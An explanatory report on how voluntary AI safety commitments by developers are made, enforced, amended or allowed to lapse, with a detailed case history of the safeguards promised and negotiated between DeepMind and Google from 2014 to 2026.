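# Enforcing and abandoning voluntary governance commitments by AI developers

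## What AI developers have promised and who can hold them to it

AI developers have promised to set up safety boards, limit military use of their technology, publish test results and stop development if the risks grow too large. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required it. Some voluntary commitments are only statements on a website, while others create a governance arrangement, meaning a body, rule or procedure that decides how a company builds and uses AI, or limits who may decide.

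A developer announces a commitment by promising it in public, and has implemented it once the necessary people, money, powers and procedures exist and are in use. Months can pass between the two. At the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the institute access for this testing. All four had announced the commitment but, if that report is right, at most one had implemented it.

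### The forms a commitment takes

A promise's force depends less on its wording than on who receives it, who can change it, who can see whether the developer keeps it, and who can take the developer to court if it does not. The table lists the forms of promise roughly from weakest to strongest. An undertaking, in the second-last row, is a formal promise that a company makes to a regulator, often to settle or avoid a case.

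| Form | To whom the developer makes the promise | Who can change it | Who can see whether the developer keeps it | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The public at large | The developer alone, at any time | Staff; outsiders only through what the developer publishes or staff disclose | Nobody over the promise as such; a consumer regulator if the statement misled customers |
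| Signed pledge | The other signatories and the public | Each signatory for itself, by withdrawing | Mostly the signatory, which reports on itself | As for a public statement |
| Published safety framework | The public, customers and staff | The developer, through its own approval procedure | Staff, any reviewer the developer hires, and readers of its reports | As for a public statement; also a public authority where a statute obliges the developer to follow its framework |
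| Promise to a government | The government, with the public watching | The developer; the government can object but seldom has a veto | The government, as far as the developer gives it access | Usually nobody; the government if the document is a contract |
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together, unless the terms let one side act alone | The parties; outsiders seldom, because many contracts are confidential | The parties, and sometimes a third party whom they meant to benefit |
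| Corporate charter or trust | Shareholders, or the beneficiaries or purpose of the trust | Directors and shareholders by the vote the charter requires; for a trust, whoever its terms name | Directors, trustees and shareholders with inspection rights | Directors, trustees and some shareholders; a state attorney general where a charity is involved |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator | The developer, only with the consent of the regulator or a court | The regulator, which can usually demand documents | The regulator |
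| Statute (a duty, whatever the developer has promised) | The public, through the legislature | The legislature | The enforcing agency, and anyone who reads the disclosures the law requires | Whoever the statute names: often a public authority, sometimes injured people |

The last column depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A promise to the general public usually gives no one standing, because a person who objects when a company drops its safety policy has, in most cases, lost nothing that a court will recognise. The other party to a contract is better placed, because the developer made the promise to that party and took something in return. A statute can give standing to people who would otherwise have none, or reserve it for a public authority.

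This ranking is rough. A contract constrains a developer strongly while the other party wants to enforce it, but hardly at all once that party changes its mind or comes to depend on the developer for business. A charter offers little protection against a shareholder with enough votes to amend it.

If a developer has a parent company, meaning one that owns enough of it to appoint and remove its directors, the directors who might refuse to abandon a commitment keep their seats only as long as the parent wants them there. The developer's promise also doesn't normally bind the parent, because the law treats the two as separate persons. Anyone who wants a promise to cover the parent's conduct therefore needs the parent's own signature. For example, Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and the purpose of that promise was to govern Google's conduct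 as the parent.

Some developers have tried to protect their commitments through their corporate structure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one. Its Transparency Hub, a web page that tracks its voluntary commitments, also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect directors, over time a majority of them. The benefit-corporation form does less than the trust, because directors who must weigh a public purpose may still decide that commercial interests outweigh it.

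### The main collective promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight. The companies would:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with independent experts (a practice known as red-teaming);
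- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

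Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen.

How much these promises required depended largely on which models they covered. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July text, in which commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models without having to report on any of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the same company's most advanced one, which covers most flagship releases but not smaller models. It also loosened the testing commitment by asking testers to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

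In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, but neither version makes anyone responsible for deciding when that has happened. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point to a larger gap, the lack of any mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. They scored the sixteen companies on what the companies had publicly disclosed, and the average score was 53%.

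The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organisations, a more international group than the White House one. The group included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, as well as Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government had added more names by February 2025.

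The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each signatory was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not. This last promise is the most demanding in any of these collective texts, but each company sets the thresholds it must obey. Governments and other "trusted actors" were to have input. Signatories could revise their approaches as the science developed, provided they published the changes and their reasons. They also promised to be open about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the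 benefit to society. The public mostly got companies' reports on themselves, such as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report prepared for the French summit.

Some frameworks predate the Seoul promise. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. A framework is usually more specific than a pledge because it ties a named capability, such as help with making biological weapons, to named protections. The company that wrote the framework also keeps control of it.

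The newest collective promise is a White House accord that the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

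In early December, the companies had yet to implement their commitments. After a meeting with a White House task force, they agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. With these dates, outsiders can at least ask each company in January for its auditor's name. It will be harder to check whether the auditor sees enough to judge the controls.

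### Never implemented, lapsed, amended or breached

A company's commitment can go unfulfilled in several ways, and each calls for different evidence and leaves different remedies. Critics tend to say in every case that the company "broke its promise."

A commitment is never implemented if the developer announces it but never provides the people, money, powers or procedures it needs. This can be hard to distinguish from a delay. The three developers that had given the UK institute no access by April 2024 could still have said that they were working on it. If there is a deadline, like the one for the accord's auditors, developers can't give that answer once the date has passed.

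A commitment lapses when a company stops acting on it without formally changing or withdrawing it. For example, a review board that met every month stops meeting, or the staff who ran a testing programme leave and the company does not replace them. Lapses are hard to see from outside because the text stays on the website. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The fact that those commitments were never withdrawn is little evidence that companies still act on them, so each company's conduct has to be checked separately.

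Formal amendment is an open change to the text by whoever has the authority to make it. Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and this third version dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Amendment may be the most honest way to weaken a commitment, even severely, because outsiders can compare the two versions and dispute the reasons. Williams and Freund make roughly this argument for Anthropic's change but worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

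A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. An outsider can establish a breach only if the commitment has a term definite enough to violate, and many voluntary commitments have none. Wang and colleagues had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators because the White House text supplied no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. An escape clause, which lets the developer set a commitment aside under stated conditions, can also mean that an apparent breach is permitted. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had such a clause in a footnote. Its broader form allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic had relied on it, many readers would have seen a broken promise, even though the policy permitted the change.

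The categories can overlap. A company that promised quarterly reviews and quietly stopped holding them has both let the commitment lapse and breached it. If it promised only to "work toward" reviews, stopping them may be only a lapse. The categories also raise different legal questions. When a company never implemented a commitment, the useful question is often whether the announcement was misleading when the company made it. If the company amended the commitment, the question is whether anyone had a right to the old version.

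### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

A voluntary commitment is one that no law required the developer to make. It can still become legally enforceable in at least four ways.

A contract is the most direct way to hold a developer to a public promise. If the developer writes the promise into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a company it is buying, the other party can sue if the developer breaks it. The agreement must be legally binding, though. A term sheet, which summarises agreed deal terms before the parties sign a full contract, usually isn't binding. A memorandum of understanding, which records what each side will do, may be binding, depending on its terms.

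A company can also write a commitment into its charter or a trust. This turns a policy into a legal duty for directors, which they or some shareholders may be able to enforce. Members of the public usually cannot enforce it, even when the charter exists for their benefit.

Consumer law can apply to a developer's public statements. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned signatories that breaking a public promise could expose them to action under it. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement is up to the commission. A deception claim is much stronger against a company that falsely tells customers it tests every model than against one that says it "intends" to share information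 and then shares little. Vague drafting therefore protects developers by making it hard to identify a breach or prove deception.

Finally, a legislature can require a practice that companies adopted voluntarily. Williams and Freund describe the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Such laws may not cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic says the voluntary policy has a threshold for models that automate AI research, but its list of the risks covered by the compliance framework doesn't include that subject. To find out whether the law requires Anthropic to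 keep a particular promise, a reader must first check which document contains it.

People can also sue a developer under a statute, and their claim may not depend on any promise the developer made. Duball reports that after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it violated the state's computer-access law. That claim does not depend on whether OpenAI had promised anything about the security of its tests.

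## DeepMind and Google: twelve years of promised safeguards

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. The next year Google's founders created a holding company, Alphabet, which became the parent of both companies. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research team to form Google DeepMind, the unit that makes the Gemini models.

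Over twelve years, Google and DeepMind's founders promised several safeguards and negotiated over others that Google never accepted. The two are easy to confuse because the most important documents, including the 2014 sale contract, are secret. The fullest account of the later negotiations is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography for which Hassabis gave interviews. Much of the rest comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The table lists the promises and the one large set of terms that never got past negotiation.

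| Date | Promise or proposal | Form | What followed in practice | Open change to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An ethics board for DeepMind's technology | Condition of the sale; unpublished | A board that met at least once | None known |
| 2014 | No military use of DeepMind's technology | Condition of the sale, according to Hassabis; unpublished | No known procedure for checking | None known |
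| 2013–14 | Control of any future AGI by an ethics board | Contract, according to one unnamed source | Unknown | None known |
| 2015–19 | A partly independent DeepMind | Term sheets; negotiated only | Google refused | Not applicable |
| 2016 | Outside review of DeepMind's health work | Public commitment | A panel with named members | DeepMind announced its closure in 2018 |
| 2018 | No support for lethal autonomous weapons | Pledge signed by DeepMind and by individuals | No known procedure for checking | None known |
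| 2018 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Google's published AI Principles | An internal review team | Yes, in February 2025 |

### The terms of the 2014 sale

According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Hassabis spent much of 2013 working out a deal to get Google's money and computing power without giving up control. Google paid about $600 million and accepted at least two conditions.

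One promised safeguard was an ethics board. According to *Deep Mind* (2018), the companies did not mention it when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. In early February 2014, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, could only ask what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as an example of the company leading on ethics, but they refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had formally met.

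The other condition concerned military use. Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement ruled out using any technology from DeepMind "for military or intelligence purposes". The quotation comes from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. In a 2024 article on Google's military customers, TIME describes the promise as covering military or surveillance purposes. The difference would matter if a police force used DeepMind's technology to watch crowds, which is surveillance but not obviously military or intelligence work. Only the contract could show whether that use was ruled out.

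Both versions also leave unclear which technology the promise covered. While DeepMind was a separate laboratory, people could ask where a given system came from, but the merger of April 2023 made that much harder. Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the merger was meant to speed up progress and help develop more capable systems safely. Since then a joint team has built Google's main models, so a promise about "DeepMind's technology" now covers either nearly all of Google's advanced AI or very little of it.

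### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's article also described what may be the strongest safeguard in this history, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that DeepMind and Google signed it in the year before the sale, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. It put an Ethics Board in control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. According to the same source, this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most valuable and most dangerous technology, and Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own.

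If the source is right, the parent company had signed a contract under which the board would have decided who controlled the technology. Corporate ethics boards almost never have that power. They usually advise managers, who are free to ignore them.

The evidence is thin, however. Hodson spoke to 25 people for the article but attributes the contract's contents to one of them. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board but did not give its full membership. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, neither confirming nor denying that it exists, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

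Later retellings made the story more confusing. Futurism's *Internal Safeguards* puts Hassabis and the original team in control of the board. Hodson did not go that far, since three seats are a majority only on a board of five or fewer. An anonymous blog post, *Google is Afraid of Losing Control of Its DeepMind AI* (2019), says instead that Google would take control of DeepMind's AI as soon as it reached AGI. The post cites The Economist's reporting for this, but Hodson reported the opposite. Neither retelling offers any evidence of its own. The blog post also treats the board as an early form of DeepMind Ethics & Society, which was a separate research unit. DeepMind set up the unit in 2017 to study questions such as how to keep AI under meaningful human control, according to *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017).

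A more serious conflict is with TIME, which reported that the independent ethics board DeepMind's leaders had hoped for met only once, and that Google's AI Principles soon replaced it. Hodson, writing in March 2019, describes a board that still held its powers. Nothing in the public record settles the conflict, but both accounts could be right. A board whose main power begins only when AGI arrives might have no reason to meet for years and still keep its rights on paper. Or there may have been two bodies, one made up mostly of outsiders and another created by the contract.

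It is also not known who would decide that AGI had arrived, though the whole arrangement would depend on that decision. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff in a message that he felt AGI was close. His message and one that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent the same day set out who would run Google DeepMind from then on. Neither message mentions an ethics board or a review agreement.

### One meeting at SpaceX

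Mallaby gives the clearest account of the board at work. It met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and reached no conclusions. That December Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main competitors.

In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board was "progressing very well". If Mallaby and TIME are both right, the board had held its only meeting five months earlier and had decided nothing. Hassabis may have been thinking of private conversations between members, or of work on a new set of members. But a listener in 2016 would have understood that a working board was overseeing DeepMind, and nobody outside the company could find out otherwise, because it kept the board's membership and agenda secret.

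The ethics board was partly implemented, since it had members and they met. It then appears to have lapsed, but no one announced its end, and as late as 2019 a careful journalist reported that it would control AGI.

### Project Mario

According to Mallaby, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google from 2015 to 2019, in talks called Project Mario, over a plan to spin the laboratory out as a partly independent company. Google made no promise in these talks that it later broke, but they show what the founders thought the 2014 terms lacked.

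The central idea was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, its parent and independent outsiders. Neither DeepMind nor its parent would have had a majority, so the independent members would have decided disagreements between the two. If the parent had also given up its usual power to remove the other six directors, DeepMind could have refused a military contract that its parent wanted, unless at least two of the outsiders voted with the parent.

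The two sides got as far as term sheets, which are not usually binding. The founders also had a $5 billion plan to leave if Google would not agree. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered losses at that rate for more than a decade, although its costs were rising. Leaving would still have been hard, because Alphabet was the sole shareholder and owned the company's research. The founders could have taken only the colleagues who chose to follow them. One of Hodson's sources said Alphabet had also delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

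Pichai refused the spin-out. Accounts disagree about when the effort ended. Mallaby says the talks ran until 2019, while TIME describes a failed bid for autonomy in 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relays a Wall Street Journal story from May 2021. The failure may only have become public in 2021, or DeepMind may have tried again.

Google had strong reasons to keep control, whatever Pichai said in private. It had bought DeepMind outright and was covering its losses. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, about a quarter of what it spent on staff. A spin-out would have left Alphabet paying for research that six directors it had not chosen could withhold. AI was also becoming central to Google's products, and a chief executive would be reluctant to let an outside board decide whether Search could use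 the company's best models. Google could also fairly argue that it is accountable to shareholders, courts and regulators for what its technology does, while the independent directors of a spun-out laboratory might not be accountable to anyone in particular.

The founders' protection at the top of Alphabet also weakened over time. Hodson describes Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. A promise that depends on one executive's goodwill is at risk whenever that executive leaves, and the 3-3-3 board would have guarded against that risk.

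### The health panel

DeepMind's health division had the most open oversight. Suleyman launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient's condition was worsening. Because the work needed confidential records from National Health Service hospitals, he set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. Unlike the ethics board, the panel had publicly named members and published annual reports.

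The members disagreed about how much the panel could do. Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said that Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought it offered more radical governance than Bracken wanted, because its members could speak freely while company directors owe a duty of confidentiality. The panel could tell the public what it found, but it had no vote on what DeepMind did next.

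That weakness became clear within a year. On 8 November 2018 Google announced its own health division, Google Health, and five days later DeepMind said that Streams and its team would move there. Documents released under freedom of information law show that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel closed as part of the change. DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British company's health work and was unlikely to suit a global effort. It described the move as a way to combine the two companies' work with greater resources.

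The explanation is partly convincing, since a panel of British experts would have been an odd overseer for hospitals in other countries. But the people the panel had been reviewing made the decision to close it, and the same concern was as good a reason to enlarge it or to keep it for the British hospitals.

Suleyman had also written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services. Hodson wrote that this promise seemed to have been broken when Streams became a Google service. DeepMind replied that no hospital contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data to provide its other products. On that reading, the promise covered only Google's other products, but Suleyman's wording was broader and gave patients no reason to suspect such a limit.

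### The weapons pledge and the AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, and uses that violated international law and human rights.

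As TIME points out, the list still allowed Google to develop technology that might cause harm if the company judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and to sell AI to armed forces. The weapons and surveillance clauses were firmer because they had no such balancing test, but the weapons clause depended on the phrase "principal purpose". A general model that an army uses for both paperwork and target lists does not have injury as its principal purpose.

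The principles applied to all of Google's AI, while the 2014 condition had applied only to DeepMind's. But they permitted most of the military work that the earlier condition had ruled out. If the principles did replace the ethics board, as TIME reports, DeepMind's staff ended up with a narrower ban, though it was public and they had not been able to read the earlier one.

The pledge came a month later and went further, but only on lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked companies and researchers to promise not to help develop, make, sell or use these weapons, or support anyone else in doing so. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals. Google did not sign, so the pledge never covered its cloud business, which would later sell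 the models.

Google set up a team called Responsible Innovation, or RESIN, that reviewed projects against the company's principles. In early 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left the role, and Google split the roughly 30 staff into two groups. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Google spokesperson said that 90% of them would move to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's services. The principles stayed the same, nobody appears to have lost a job, and the reviews may have continued in trust and safety.

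TIME reported in 2024 that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into cloud software sold to several governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defence. Google responded that its contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus, was not directed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into how governments use its cloud. If so, Google might struggle to tell whether Israel's use matched the contract's stated purpose.

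In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were Google Cloud customers, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new body to prevent such use in future. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied at a staff meeting that June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, Ibrahim said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service. This promise covered only what DeepMind itself would build, so it was much narrower than the 2014 sale condition as Hassabis recalls it, which covered anyone's use of DeepMind's technology. Selling that technology to a defence ministry is hard to reconcile with such a condition. Google may have obtained a release from it, or the contract's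 wording may have been narrower than Hassabis recalls. Otherwise Google had stopped honouring the condition by 2024 without telling anyone.

### The 2025 rewrite and the Pentagon agreement

Google openly amended the AI Principles on 4 February 2025, removing the list of applications it would not pursue, including the bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change in a joint post. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new text still refers to international law and human rights, and it commits Google to pursuing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

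In an interview after the update, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that Hassabis had just announced the changes, so both statements cannot be true. Hassabis arguably had a point, because weighing benefits against risks had been part of the principles since 2018. But Google removed the firm bans that had stood beside that test. With only the balancing test left, managers can decide each case as it comes up, instead of following a rule set before any customer was waiting. This was a very large change for anyone who wanted to know whether Google would sell AI for weapons.

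The change mattered within a year. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", which would leave the law as the only limit on using them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which hurt its business with other companies. OpenAI signed an agreement and said it protected the same limits Anthropic had wanted, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

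Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026. Turner, who had spent months campaigning against such a deal, learned of it from a group chat and writes that Google never announced it internally. By Turner's account, the agreement reportedly has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's and contains no binding concession to the employees who had objected. Google had more to lose by refusing than it would have had a year earlier, as it had seen from what happened to Anthropic. But it reportedly withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its internal process could still stop some military projects.

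The agreement did not violate the AI Principles as they stood at the time, because Google had removed the relevant bans 14 months earlier. But it looks incompatible with the 2014 condition as Hassabis describes it, since supplying a defence ministry with models for classified work is a military use on any ordinary reading.

The weapons pledge is the hardest case. Turner thinks a company supports autonomous weapons when it supplies its best models to a military that wants such weapons and signs away its right to restrict how the models are used. A signatory might answer that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it, and that nobody has shown that the Pentagon uses Gemini in an autonomous weapon. This answer is less convincing because Google kept no way of finding out. Turner argues that signatories should explain publicly why staying at Google is consistent with the pledge,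 say that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and does not hold a separate chief executive title (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

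The reasons for the change are disputed. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, present it as Hassabis's own choice, to give him time to shape how the world handles AGI. Nolan also cites commercial trouble, as the next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors. Outsiders quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) saw the change as a bad sign for Google, and one thought Hassabis cared more about long-term research than about the coding tools Google needed to compete. No public evidence connects the change to safety or the Pentagon agreement.

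Hassabis's move still matters for safety because so much had come to depend on his position. According to the messages, his role is to advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on strategy. They give him no veto over contracts or model releases. Dean left Google the same day to co-found a public benefit corporation. Google said the two moves were unconnected, Axios reports. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, which is close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted from a spin-out.

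Later that month the Wall Street Journal, citing an internal email, reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that the team's work includes testing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studying how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about their ability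 to detect threats. All three accounts seem to be based on the Journal's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

Google had made the opposite argument two years earlier. In April 2024 it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. If being close to the builders helped then, moving away from them should do some harm now. The move might also help, since a team outside DeepMind doesn't depend for its budget on the managers whose models it tests. Global affairs is an odd choice for independence, however, because its job is to argue Google's case to governments. No published commitment specified where the team should sit, so Google could move it without amending one.

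### Personal trust or binding structures

After the spin-out failed, Hassabis changed his mind about how to keep AI safe inside a large company. In interviews with Mallaby that Turner quotes, he recalls wanting at first to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that hold even if the people involved can't rely on one another. He then decided to put that energy into building trust with Google's leaders, so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

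DeepMind's history offers some support for this. Hassabis doubts that a governance board would do the right thing at a critical moment, and nobody has identified anything that the board that met at SpaceX did. Outside directors learn what managers choose to tell them, often late. A senior executive hears about a problem while there is still time to change the plan, and can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. A parent company that resents a board can also deny it money or information without breaking a rule, but it has reason to listen to someone whose research it needs. Hodson wrote in 2019 that many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which gave him power that no contract had conferred.

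Turner replies by asking what Hassabis's seat at the table has achieved. Hassabis had that seat when Google dropped the weapons ban and when it signed the Pentagon agreement, whose terms Turner considers close to the worst imaginable. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. Turner also objects that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, because the executive's salary, shares and friendships all depend on the company. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

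Some of this is guesswork. Turner did not take part in the negotiations and infers from the result that Google's senior scientists never threatened to resign. Turner also concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Private influence is hard to judge because outsiders often can't see what it prevented. That also counts against relying on it as a safeguard, since they may not be able to tell when it has failed.

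DeepMind's history doesn't show that structures work in general either. The ethics board and the health panel were both structures, and they ended when the companies they oversaw no longer wanted them. Turner argues for bodies that a parent company cannot close on its own, and DeepMind never had one that is known to have worked. The 3-3-3 board might have been one, but Google turned it down, and Hassabis settled on personal trust only after that. It is hard to know how much this was a considered judgement about boards and how much he was making the best of what Google would allow.

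The approach also depends on Hassabis keeping his position. Since August 2026, Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai, and Hassabis has advised them both.

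## How a commitment stops working while its text stands

The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind seems to have stopped meeting, but nobody withdrew the promise. Other AI commitments have lapsed because a company withheld resources, disbanded a team, let a deadline pass or changed its legal form.

The table lists the main ways a commitment can lapse while its text stands. The last column gives wording that would have prevented the lapse or at least made it an obvious breach.

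| Route | What usually starts it | What an outsider sees | Wording that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body never starts work, or stops meeting | Nobody appoints the members, or some resign | An announcement, then no minutes or reports | A date for the first meeting, a minimum number of meetings a year, and a deadline for filling empty seats |
| The company does not deliver promised money or computing power | Other projects compete for the same budget | Usually nothing until staff talk | An amount for each year, a method of calculating it, and a published yearly figure |
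| The company dissolves or moves the responsible team | Its leaders resign, or managers reorganise | Departures, and perhaps a statement that the work continues elsewhere | A named post that takes over the commitment if the team closes |
| A deadline passes | The work is late, or nobody is in charge of it | A missing document | A date, a list of what the document must contain, and a duty to explain any delay in public |
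| The company reads a trigger word narrowly | A product is ready before the safeguard is | An argument about a word such as "deployment" | A definition that outsiders can check, and someone independent to settle doubtful cases |
| The company drops a legal status | The owners decide that it no longer suits them | A filing in a public register that few people read | A duty to announce the change before it takes effect |
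| The company merges into another | A sale or a reorganisation | A new name and a new parent company | A duty to make any buyer adopt the commitment in writing |

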